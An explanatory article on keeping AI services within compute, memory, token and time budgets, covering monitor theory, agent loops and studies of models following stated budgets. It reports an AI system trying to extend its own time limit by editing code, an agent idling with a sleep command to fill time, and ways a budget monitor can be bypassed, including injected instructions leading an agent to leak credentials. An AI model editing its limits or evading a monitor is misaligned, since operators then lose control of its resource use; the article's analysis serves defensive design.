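# Enforcing compute, memory and time budgets for AI services in the execution environment

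## AI services, resource budgets and the places a budget can be kept

A resource budget is the largest amount of some resource, such as processor time, memory or money, that a computer program may use for a task. Operators of shared computers have long set such budgets so that one user's program cannot take the resources another's needs. They now also set them for AI services, which are AI systems that perform a defined task on request, with limited resources and time. An AI service may translate a document, answer a customer or fix a bug in a program. When a service uses a language model to choose each step during the task, nobody knows beforehand how much of each resource the task will use.

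An operator can ask the model to use resources sparingly, or rely on the software around the model to deny it further resources once the budget is used up. That software may be the operating system, a container (a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine) or a gateway (a program through which all model and tool calls must pass). How reliably the software enforces the budget depends more on ordinary systems engineering than on machine learning.

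### Drexler's definition of a service

The idea that an AI service is bounded by definition comes from K. Eric Drexler, who worked on it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that forecasts of advanced AI should start from services rather than from a single mind-like machine. He used "service" to mean a task that a system does for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a summary of the report, Shah (2019) defined a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

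Drexler contrasted this with an older picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agent with open-ended goals. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), list the default goals of an AGI agent as resources and autonomy, and the default goal of a service as task completion. One of his examples of a service is Google's translation system. Its only goal is to translate the sentence it has received, and a more capable version would have no wider goal. He also recalls Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. A narrow goal therefore doesn't by itself limit the resources a task uses; someone also has to decide how much the task is worth.

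In current engineering, an "agent" is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. It doesn't need open-ended goals. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that many services, including self-driving cars, are agents that pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. A coding agent is a service in his sense if it takes one bug report, returns one patch and something then makes it stop.

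Drexler says little about that proviso. He writes that competitive systems "must deliver results in bounded times and with bounded resources", but his reason is economic. Customers will not wait for ever or pay without limit, so developers optimise their systems for cost, which removes work that does not serve the task. This is a plausible claim about tendencies across a market, but it gives no assurance that a particular run will stay within bounds when a service gets stuck and keeps trying. Drexler offers his control measures as things to explore, and does not claim that any one of them is necessary or sufficient.

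### Services that nobody has inspected

The gap matters more when no person wrote the service. Drexler expects AI research and development to become a set of services too, including one that develops new services, so one system may design, train and test another. He also points out that developing a service can take far more computation and time than a typical use of the finished product. The builder and the product therefore need separate budgets, and the product's budget can be much smaller.

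Deep learning produces networks whose internal encodings are often incomprehensible, and Drexler thinks it unwise to count on transparency in future systems. An operator who receives a service built on such a network may not know whether it starts helper processes, what it does when a tool returns nonsense, or whether some rare input makes it loop. Testing reduces this uncertainty for inputs similar to those tested.

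Drexler's answer is to put controls at the boundary of the component. A system cannot use information that it never received, whatever its internal workings, and he holds that considerations of this sort apply equally to trained networks and hand-written programs. He runs this together with the argument from optimisation, though, and the two deserve different degrees of trust. Optimisation for cost makes a service frugal only if the process that built it really did charge for computation, which is one more thing that nobody has inspected. An external cap on processor time needs no such history. It means the same for ten lines of hand-written code as for an enormous network, because the meter counts the time and needs no theory of what the time is for. (Whether a service that stays within its cap is therefore safe is a separate and harder matter.)

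### The agent loop

Budgets matter most for services built as agents, because an agent's cost depends on how often it goes round its loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* places this loop at the heart of every AI agent, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives it in a single line: ask the model what to do, run the tool, feed the result back, and repeat. At slightly greater length:

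1. A program sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and the record of the work so far.
2. The model returns text. The text is either a request to use a tool (run this command, open this file) or a final message.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it and collects the result.
4. The program adds the result to the record and goes back to step 1.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a single turn of conversation can include many rounds of this. The turn ends when the model produces an ordinary message, such as an announcement that it has added a file. Nothing in the four steps fixes the number of rounds. The surrounding program checks for the final message, and in that sense it decides when the loop is done, as ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* says. But unless the program has its own limit, it continues until the model writes that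 message.

The loop has four separate parts, and people commonly call all of them "the AI". The model is a trained network that turns text into more text; it does not open files or run commands by itself. The harness is the program that runs the loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the Codex harness does not depend on a particular model, which suggests how separable the two are. The tools run on their own machine, or at least in a sandbox, an environment that confines a program to the resources and interfaces it has been given. The model runs on servers, the fourth part, often in a data centre owned by the model's vendor.

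This division determines what a meter can measure. If an operator limits the sandbox to two processor cores, the limit covers the compilers, tests and scripts that the agent starts there. It does not cover the computation behind the model's replies, which runs on the vendor's servers. The operator sees that computation only as tokens, the units of text by which vendors meter and bill model use. An agent can therefore run up a large bill while its sandbox is almost idle.

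### Levels, rates and totals

The resources differ in what their meters count, and also in what sort of quantity comes out.

| Resource | What the meter counts | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor share | Cores in use at once | Rate |
| Processor time | Seconds of computing, added up over all cores | Total |
| Elapsed time | Seconds on the clock since the start | Total |
| Memory | Bytes in use now | Level |
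| Processes | Running programs now | Level |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Total |
| Calls | Requests to a model or a tool | Total |
| Money | Tokens and machine time, multiplied by their prices | Total |

Processor time and elapsed time are easy to confuse, but either can exceed the other. Two cores running at full load for ten minutes use twenty minutes of processor time. An agent that spends ten minutes waiting for a reply from the model servers uses almost none.

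A level can fall again: a program that frees memory has more to draw on afterwards. A total only grows. For this reason a limit on a level or a rate leaves the total open, since a service that may hold 4 GB of memory may hold it for a minute or for a year. To get from a rate to a total, one needs the clock. If u(t) is the number of cores in use at time t, the processor time used up to time T is

U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt,

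and a cap of R cores gives U(T) ≤ R × T. The right-hand side is a finite budget only once somebody has also capped T. (Capping T without R gives a bound too, if a poor one, because the machine has only so many cores.)

### Hard and soft limits, single calls and whole tasks

A hard limit makes the infrastructure refuse or stop work, whatever the model does. A soft limit is a stated limit or an alert threshold that does not itself stop anything. Examples include an e-mail to the operator when spending reaches 80 per cent of the monthly budget, or an instruction telling the model to stay under a million tokens. Soft limits are useful because a service that is told its allowance can plan to finish within it, but they leave the decision to stop to a person or the model.

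Limits also differ in how much work they cover. A per-call limit applies to one model request, tool run or process, and resets for the next. A cumulative budget applies to the total across all of a task's calls, including retries and calls made by sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. If each call may use at most c tokens and the task makes n calls, the total is at most n × c, so a per-call limit caps the total only if n is also limited.

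The two distinctions are independent. A hard per-call limit can still let total use grow without bound, and a cumulative budget may be only a request. Drexler's definition includes bounded resources for a task, so it requires a cumulative budget. That budget must also be hard if the bound is to hold for a service that nobody has inspected.

### Where the budget can sit

A budget can sit in the model, in the harness, or in infrastructure that the service cannot alter.

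An operator can keep a budget in the model by telling the model its allowance, or training it to be sparing, and then trusting the result. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's engineers changed their harness to compensate, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the habit, so the change was no longer needed. A context window is not a budget, and Anthropic gives no figures. Still, if behaviour near a known limit can change this much between models, an operator has to recheck a budget kept in the model with every new release.

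A harness can do better, because it is ordinary software and can count rounds or tokens exactly. Its weakness is where it runs. Anthropic at first ran the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container, so the code that Claude wrote ran beside the credentials for other systems. The engineers feared that an attacker would plant instructions in something the model reads and lead it to hand over those credentials. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. That is about the worst case for a budget, because the original session's counter would remain accurate but would not include the resources used by the new sessions.

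Anthropic's engineers put the credentials out of the sandbox's reach rather than narrowing what each one permitted, because a narrow credential still relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with it. They also moved the harness out of the container. By Anthropic's own measurements, this cut the median wait for the first token of a reply by roughly 60 per cent, since sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start.

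The argument about credentials also applies to meters. A counter that the service's own code can access is reliable only if that code behaves correctly. For this purpose, a component counts as infrastructure if the service cannot change or bypass it, regardless of who wrote it. An operating-system kernel normally qualifies, as does a gateway that holds the only credentials for the model servers. A harness on a separate machine qualifies with respect to code in the sandbox, though a bug in the harness can still make the count wrong.

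Different parties can control different limits on an AI service. For example, Anthropic lets customers host the sandbox on their own machines while Anthropic runs the agent loop. These customers can directly limit the tools' memory and processor share, but they depend on Anthropic for any hard limit inside the loop or on the model servers.

### An example: a service that repairs bugs

Take a service that repairs software bugs. A client sends it a bug report and a copy of the code, and it returns a patch. For each repair the operator allows:

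- 2 processor cores
- 4 GB of memory
- 30 minutes of elapsed time
- 1 million tokens in total, counting what the model reads as well as what it writes
- at most 1,000 output tokens per model call

ByteByteGo describes a typical run, in which the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a problem reported by a style checker and runs the tests one last time.

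Each limit guards against a different kind of failure. A test that loads an enormous data file hits the memory limit. A test that waits for a network reply that never comes uses hardly any processor time and no tokens, so only the 30-minute time limit stops it. A test caught in an endless calculation may keep one core busy, which is within the allowance of two, so again only the time limit stops it, after it has used 30 of a possible 60 minutes of processor time. An agent that keeps editing and failing the tests can stay within every limit on the machine and use tokens until it reaches the limit of one million or the half hour runs out. The cap of 1,000 output tokens cuts off a reply that is too long but doesn't limit the number of replies.

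The half-hour limit needs the most care because a clock kept in a container restarts from zero when the container is replaced. In the design that Anthropic describes, the harness treats a failed container as a failed tool call and reports the failure to the model. If the model decides to retry, the harness can start a new container from a standard recipe. A 30-minute limit on the container therefore applies to each call, and three containers in a row can run for an hour and a half. To limit the repair as a whole, the operator has to keep the clock somewhere that persists after the container fails.

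## What can be guaranteed by watching a program and stopping it

A monitor is a component outside a program that watches what the program does and can stop it. A clock that keeps running after a container fails is a simple example. Computer security has a theory of what monitors can guarantee. It predates language models by decades but applies to them unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how the watched program chooses its steps.

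### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. Controlling who can use a computer does not protect it against people who are already authorised to use it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that the defence had to be in whatever controlled the running of programs. The report describes a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do.

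Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every reference passes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. The check must be small enough to analyze completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in every case. Anderson didn't think trial attacks could replace this analysis, since they can reveal flaws but can't show that a system is secure.

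The GCOS III operating system failed on all three counts. A hardware register kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but the program called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check switched off. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. Several exercises had also shown that attackers could get through it.

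Anderson's monitor decides whether a user may read a certain file, and it can give the same answer every time. A monitor that enforces a budget must record past use, because the 501st model call may exceed the limit even if it is identical to the 500th. It must also attribute each call to the right task. Anderson's concept assumes that users are correctly identified, and a gateway that counts calls against the wrong task will keep the wrong total.

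### Safety and liveness

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor with a memory can enforce. His monitor observes each step that a program is about to take and ends the run if that step would break the policy. It has a record of the steps so far, but no information about future steps or about other ways the run could have gone. Schneider derived three conditions that any policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

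1. The policy judges each run by itself. A ban on leaking information fails here, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it. The monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope of a better ending, since the run may stop at any moment.
3. A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

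Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which means, informally, that something bad never happens. A budget is a safety property. Let c(a) be the cost of step a, never negative, and let B be the budget. The policy allows a run a₁, a₂, a₃, … if

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B for every n.

The sum depends only on a single run. Once it exceeds B it stays above B, and any run that exceeds B does so at a particular step. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, starting at zero. Before each step, it adds that step's cost and halts the program if the result would exceed B. Schneider points out that some safety properties need a monitor whose memory grows without bound. A budget monitor only has to store the running total, which never exceeds B.

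"A result will arrive" is a liveness property, which means it requires something good to happen eventually. No unfinished run violates it, because the result may still come at the next step. A monitor enforcing this property therefore never has a reason to halt the program, and halting it would only ensure that no result came. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, the operator of the bug-repair service can guarantee that a repair never uses more than a million tokens, but not that it produces a patch, because a repair halted before its first step also stays within budget.

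Monitors for safety properties can be combined. If one monitor enforces a token budget and another enforces a limit on processor time, running both enforces both limits. The operator can place the first in a gateway and the second in the kernel without connecting them.

Schneider also allows the monitor to refuse the offending step and notify the program instead of killing it. The program can then try something else. A gateway would normally treat an agent that has used up its tokens this way. The agent can't then summarise its unfinished work, because the summary would take another model call, so an operator who wants one has to reserve some tokens for it.

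### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

Not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that the system may not deny anyone a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property because a denial that lasts too long is a definite bad event. But a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no further steps.

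Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built a general theory on this difference. They divided actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Basin and colleagues illustrate the division with two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor counts ticks and refuses logins until enough time has passed, so it can enforce this rule.
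- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks nothing has gone wrong yet, since the delivery may still come. The next event may be a fourth tick, which breaks the rule and which the monitor cannot refuse.

Under the generalised definition of safety, every violation has to be traceable to an action that the monitor could have prevented. A gateway can therefore enforce "no model call after minute 30" on an AI service, because it can refuse the call, but no monitor can enforce "a patch by minute 30". A client who needs a patch by then has to rely on something else, such as the service's record on similar bugs.

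The same reasoning applies to tokens. A gateway can block a request before forwarding it, but if it waits for the complete reply, it can count the tokens only after the vendor's servers have used them. Forwarding the request is the last action this gateway controls, so it must allow or block the request based on the most tokens the reply could use. If nobody has set a maximum, this gateway cannot enforce a token budget, even though the budget is a safety property.

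### Why nobody can simply check beforehand

It would be better to know before a run whether a program will stay within its budget, but no method can establish this for every program. The obstacle is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stays within a budget of 1,000 model calls on every input, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P that makes no model calls, and any fixed input to P, we can write a second program that ignores its own input, runs P on the fixed input until it finishes, and then makes 1,001 model calls. The second program exceeds the budget exactly when P halts, so deciding whether it stays within the budget would also decide whether P halts.

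In principle, one can check in advance whether a program will always stay within a fixed number of processor steps. The program can read only a limited amount of input in that many steps, so one could run it on every input up to that length and count the steps. This is impractical, because a program with time to read 1,000 bits would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the budget can grow with the size of the input, such a check is generally impossible.

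A counter can enforce a budget B without predicting what the program will do. At each step it compares the total used so far with B, and it stops the program if continuing would exceed B. In effect, the operator runs a modified program that behaves like the original until the budget runs out and then ends. Every program run this way stays within budget, including those that nobody can analyse.

The drawback is that the counter may stop a program one step before it would have finished. Aspinall and colleagues, in *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices*, add that monitoring itself consumes resources and that somebody has to write code to recover from failed runs. They therefore prefer each program to come with a proof that it will stay within its resource limits.

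### Proofs of resource bounds

The halting problem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not methods that handle some programs and reject or give up on the rest. *Resource Bound Certification* (Crary and Weirich, 2000) presents a type system that certifies a limit on a program's running time. A type system is a set of rules that a compiler can check against the program's text. The limit can depend on the program's arguments, so a sorting program may take longer for a longer list.

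Their system checks a bound that somebody has supplied. Automatic amortised resource analysis, which Hoffmann and Jost (2022), in *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis*, survey, also finds the bound. It works like prepayment. Each element of the input carries some credit, and the program has to pay for its operations out of that credit. Say a program receives a list of n files and runs one check on each. If it starts with q units and every file carries p units, its use cannot exceed

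q + p × n.

The analysis leaves p and q as unknowns, collects inequalities from the parts of the program, and usually passes them to a linear-programming solver. In 2003 the method found linear bounds on the memory use of simple functional programs. Researchers have since extended it to polynomial bounds, to running time and blockchain computation fees, and to parallel programs.

Linux applies a cruder check to eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel to change its behaviour without replacing it (*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024). Each program must pass a verifier before it can run. Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* that the verifier cannot solve the halting problem, so it treats a program as too long unless it can prove otherwise. The verifier therefore rejects some harmless programs.

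The verifier also gives up after inspecting one million instructions. According to the eBPF Docs, both the length of the code and the number of branches count towards this limit, because the verifier follows the different branches of a program. The limit applies to the instructions inspected during checking, not to those the program later executes.

All three methods need something in the program or its input that limits the number of repetitions, and an ordinary agent loop has no such limit. An analysis of the harness has to treat the model's reply as outside input, and every reply might contain another tool request, so the number of rounds has no upper bound. Amortised analysis fails because there is nothing to attach the credit to. One bug report may need three rounds and another of the same length three hundred. Some of the code does not exist when the analysis runs, because the model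 will write it during the task. No one knows how to prove from the weights of a large trained network when it will produce its final message.

Capping the loop limits the model's total output. If the harness continues only while both the reply contains a tool request and fewer than 200 rounds have passed, then with one call per round and a limit of 1,000 output tokens per call, the model can write at most 200,000 tokens, whatever they contain.

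Mok and Yu (2002) use the same device in *TINMAN*, a system for checking C programs that arrive over a network. Where the analyser cannot find a limit for a loop, the programmer states one, and the receiving computer monitors it. They give the principle as "Check the verifiable. Monitor the unverifiable." In one example, the programmer states that a loop forwarding messages runs at most 64 times. The analyser can then bound the loop's running time at 472 units plus 64 times the time needed to forward one message.

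The verifiable part of an agent is the few lines of code that count rounds and end the loop. Proving those lines correct doesn't require understanding the model, and they are short enough to meet Anderson's size requirement.

### Five premises for a resource guarantee

The case for limits in the infrastructure is an argument with five premises. A task's total use of a resource cannot exceed its budget B if:

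1. Every use of the resource passes through the monitor.
2. The service cannot alter the monitor or its count.
3. The meter never records less than the service uses.
4. The monitor can stop any piece of work before it takes use past the limit.
5. One limit covers the whole task, including retries and sub-agents.

To see why the conclusion follows, let cᵢ be what step i really uses and mᵢ what the monitor charges for it. The monitor lets a step through only if the charges so far, plus the new one, come to no more than B. After n steps, therefore,

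c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ m₁ + … + mₙ ≤ B.

The first inequality is the third premise. The second inequality holds because the monitor applies its rule to an unaltered count (the second premise) and does so in time (the fourth). The first and fifth premises ensure that the sum on the left includes all of the task's use.

The derivation does not depend on the model's intentions or training, so it holds whether a service is confused or trying to escape its limit. The model's abilities matter only because they affect whether the premises are true. A more capable model may bypass or break into the monitor in a way that a weaker one would have missed.

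The first two premises come from Anderson's report, and the fourth comes from Schneider and from Basin and colleagues. The third and fifth become important when the monitor enforces a limit on a quantity, because it must then keep a total that could be wrong, whereas a simple access check keeps no total. Anderson also requires the monitor to be small. That requirement is not one of the five premises because a large monitor may well work, but the monitor's size affects how confident anyone can be that the premises are true.

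The bug-repair service, with its budget of one million tokens, illustrates what each premise contributes. For simplicity, assume that every model call uses exactly 50,000 tokens, that the gateway deducts each call's tokens from the budget before forwarding it, and that the agent keeps making calls for as long as it can. If all five premises hold, the gateway allows 20 calls and refuses the 21st. The table drops one premise at a time.

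| Premise dropped | What happens | Final count | Tokens really used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every use passes through the monitor | A test script finds a key to the model servers in the client's code and makes 10 calls directly | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| The service cannot alter the count | The count sits in a temporary file in the sandbox, and a clean-up script deletes it after 18 calls | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 |
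| The meter never undercounts | The meter misses 10,000 tokens of every call | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| The monitor can stop work in time | The gateway charges only after each reply, and after 19 calls the agent starts 5 at once | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| One limit covers the whole task | The container fails twice, and each new one starts with a fresh count | 1,000,000 in each container | 3,000,000 |

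An agent doesn't have to be malicious or very clever to cause any of these failures. Only the late stop shows up on the meter. In the other four cases the meter stops at exactly one million, as it would if the limit had worked, and the operator learns of the excess only from an independent record such as the vendor's bill.

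## Budgets that the model is asked or trained to keep

An operator can also tell the model its budget and rely on it to stop in time, without using a monitor. The prompt may state the budget, a running count may show the model what remains, or training may reward it for finishing within a stated length. These soft limits add little overhead and often reduce resource use substantially, and researchers have measured how closely models keep to them.

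### A number in the prompt

The simplest method is to state the budget in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a word problem to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model wrote 258 tokens when asked to reason step by step, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when given a limit of 10. It answered correctly all three times.

Han and colleagues use the term "token elasticity" for a pattern in which token use falls as the stated budget shrinks, then rises again once the budget is too small for the problem. They also saw it on college mathematics problems and in a second model. They think that a model that cannot meet the limit ignores it and goes back to reasoning at length. This is plausible but hard to confirm from output length alone.

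TALE has the model estimate a reasonable token budget for each question, then puts that budget in the prompt. On average, this cut token use by 67 per cent and accuracy by less than 3 per cent, so it works very well for saving money. But a budget in the prompt did not work as a limit even at 50 tokens, which the model exceeded by 72 per cent.

### Training a model to a length

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to keep to a stated budget. The software that runs the model inserts a special control token into the output each time the model has used another eighth of the budget, so the model reads a reminder of what is left as it writes. Wen and colleagues first trained the models on worked answers containing these tokens. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens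 whatever earns a high reward. For an answer of L tokens under a budget of B, the reward was

R = 0.7 × [correct] + 0.15 × [well formed] + 0.15 × max(1 − γ((B − L)/B)², 0),

where each bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 within the budget and 16 beyond it.

The last term falls to zero when an answer runs 25 per cent over budget. But a correct, well-formed answer still earns 0.85 however far it overruns, while a wrong one that uses exactly its budget earns 0.30. Training of this kind makes compliance one aim among several, and this reward gives it much less weight than correctness. The length term is highest when L equals B, so an answer that uses only half its budget loses as much reward as one that runs 12.5 per cent over.

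The smaller model finished within a budget of 2,000 tokens on 79.8 per cent of a set of 500 mathematics problems and exceeded it on the other 101. It kept to the budget on 95.4 per cent of problems at 4,000 tokens and 97.2 per cent at 10,000. Compliance at 2,000 tokens was 86.8 per cent before a final round of training on mixed budgets, which improved accuracy at the larger budgets. When the reasoning reached the limit, Wen and colleagues' software cut it off and allowed 50 more tokens for a final answer.

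There are other ways to train for length. *CtrlCoT* (2026) describes training on examples that each include a request for about as many tokens as the answer contains. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes training a model to state a budget first and then keep to it.

### Showing an agent what is left

An agent spends its budget over many rounds, so a figure given once at the start soon goes out of date. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Budget Tracker, a small add-on that adds a few lines after every tool result giving the number of web searches and page visits used and remaining. The paper's larger system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), uses the same count to decide whether the agent should pursue a lead or drop it.

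They tested the tracker with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult web-research questions. Without the tracker, and with 100 uses of each tool allowed, the agent answered 12.6 per cent of the questions correctly at 9.9 cents per question. With the tracker and only 10 uses of each tool, it answered 12.8 per cent correctly at 6.8 cents. The agent without the tracker made only about 14 searches per question, and it often stopped because it had settled on an answer or got stuck. The tracker therefore seems to have helped mainly by changing how the agent used its calls. The experiment didn't measure whether the agent would obey the limits on its own, because the harness ended every run in which a tool's allowance ran out.

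Anthropic offers a similar countdown for tokens, which was in beta in mid-2026 on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the company's servers insert the countdown into the conversation, where only the model can see it, and the budget covers the whole agent loop. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" because Claude may exceed it to finish an action when interrupting would be worse. Developers who need an absolute limit can set a separate cap on output tokens, which the server enforces on each request. Anthropic warns that a budget far too small for the task can lead Claude to decline the work, drastically reduce its scope or stop early.

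The countdown also differs from the total that most operators have in mind. It counts each piece of text once, when the model first reads or writes it, but the developer's program normally resends the whole history with every request. In Anthropic's example of three requests, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens, while the requests carry about 20,800 input tokens and the model writes 15,000, or about 35,800 in total. That total is nearly twice the drop in the countdown, and the gap widens as the history grows.

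Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input, which includes this repeated reading, accounts for most of the cost of coding agents, even after vendors discount text they have already processed. An agent could therefore keep to its countdown and still exceed a budget that counts everything the model reads, such as the bug-repair service's million tokens.

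### How closely agents comply

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) comes close to a direct test of whether agents keep to a stated ceiling. The agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable products, and they knew they had a budget of 5 million tokens. Many runs used up the budget, and the harness stopped them. When the researchers kept the stated budget but switched off the stop, some agents did much better, which suggests they had planned badly for the tokens they had. Many of the other poor results had nothing to do with the budget. In an experiment in *Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

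*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how well agents control how long they work. It gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each "for a full" period, which ranged from a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different period each time, and could check a clock.

| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Ran more than 5% over | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
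|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. The difference between Fable and Astra comes largely from the models, since most of the gap remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped their harnesses. The agents were told to fill a set time, though, and might do better with a maximum. Filling the time can also be wasteful. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then ran a command to sleep.

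### Forecasting one's own use

Even an agent that reliably tries to stay within its budget has to estimate how much of it the rest of the task will use. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect 500 software bugs and forecast how many tokens each repair would take. The correlation between forecast and actual use never rose above 0.39, and all the models tended to guess too low. Forecasting is hard partly because token use varies between runs on the same bug. One model's longest run on a bug, measured in tokens, was typically about twice its shortest, and runs on the same bug could differ by up to 30 times.

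Forecasts made during the work have the same bias. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs and then asked the same model, at each step, how much more it would need. They tested five models in four settings, and in all twenty combinations the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that later failed, after 60 per cent of the budget had been used, the models still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time.

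Agents asked for a range instead of a single number still often miss the true total. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges that were meant to contain the true total 90 per cent of the time. The ranges that agents gave at the start of a task contained it 52.7 per cent of the time. Those from a statistical forecaster outside the agent, trained on records of earlier runs, contained it 82.0 per cent of the time.

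Agents tend to make the opposite error when they forecast time. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, between 63 and 83 per cent of each agent's time forecasts were too high. An operator therefore can't correct both errors with the same rule of thumb.

### Why a good record is not a bound

In its best result, the fully trained BudgetThinker model kept within its budget on 97.2 per cent of tasks. If a service matches that rate and its tasks are independent, the chance that 100 of them all stay within budget is 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 6 per cent. The rate also doesn't limit the size of an overrun. One repair task that keeps retrying all night can use more compute than the 99 that stayed within budget, and unless something outside the model stops it, the total for all 100 has no limit.

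Testing can suggest that overruns are rare, but it cannot rule them out. If a service exceeds its budget in a fraction q of tasks, the chance that it stays within budget in all of n test runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once q is larger than about 3/n. So 300 runs without an overrun are still compatible with overruns in about 1 per cent of tasks.

That calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble the tests. Compliance can depend heavily on the task, as token elasticity shows for tight budgets. Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate their remaining budget, but on a different kind of task the models' scores were only 17 to 36 per cent of their scores on the original one.

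Hostile inputs are a worse case than the benchmark tasks behind these figures, which were not written to make a model overspend. The agent reads a prompt budget as text, just as it reads web pages and bug reports, and an attacker can write in those that the operator has doubled the allowance or that the job needs ten more rounds of checks. The model may ignore such claims, but that is again a matter of probability, whereas a gateway's counter does not depend on what the text means.

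A newly built model has no test runs, and its predecessor's record is poor evidence because current agents range from 4 to 63 per cent on the same test. Building a new record takes time and money. At list prices, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's 666 timed runs cost between about $3,000 and $12,000 for each agent. If one AI service builds another and puts it to work within the hour, nobody will have run such tests on the new service.

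Some systems can also change the limit itself. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research, had tried to extend a time limit by editing code it had access to. A budget that only the model keeps always has this weakness, because it violates the assumption that the service cannot alter its monitor.

### What a hard stop cannot do

The case for telling the model its budget is that only the agent can use that budget well. A gateway that refuses the next call may leave a file half edited and the client without an explanation. An agent told roughly how much budget remains can choose an approach that uses less, save its work as it goes and write a report before the end. Anthropic cites this orderly finish as one reason to use its countdown.

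An agent's judgement can also save resources before a hard limit takes effect. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model judged its task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It would have saved nothing in about half of the failed runs, because the model never judged those tasks impossible.

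An operator can have both advisory and enforced limits. Anthropic now offers an enforced cap on the cost of a session as well as its advisory countdown. When a session reaches the cap, the platform pauses it and the developer can decide whether to raise the cap (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*).

For the bug-repair service, the gateway could enforce the limit of one million tokens while the agent works to an announced budget of 800,000. After each call, the gateway would report how much of the 800,000 remains, using its own meter so that the agent works from the same count. It would also reserve the last 50,000 tokens of the million for a closing report and refuse any other call that might use them. To check whether 800,000 is realistic, the operator can follow Anthropic's advice to run typical tasks without a budget first and start from the 99th percentile of their token use.

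## Operating-system quotas and container limits on processor, memory and processes

The bug-repair service's gateway counts tokens, but the tests and compilers that the agent starts run on an ordinary computer. The operating-system kernel allocates that computer's processor time and memory, and it can refuse a program either one without the program's cooperation. Linux has an older set of limits for single processes and a newer set for groups of processes. Containers depend on the newer set.

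### Limits on a single process

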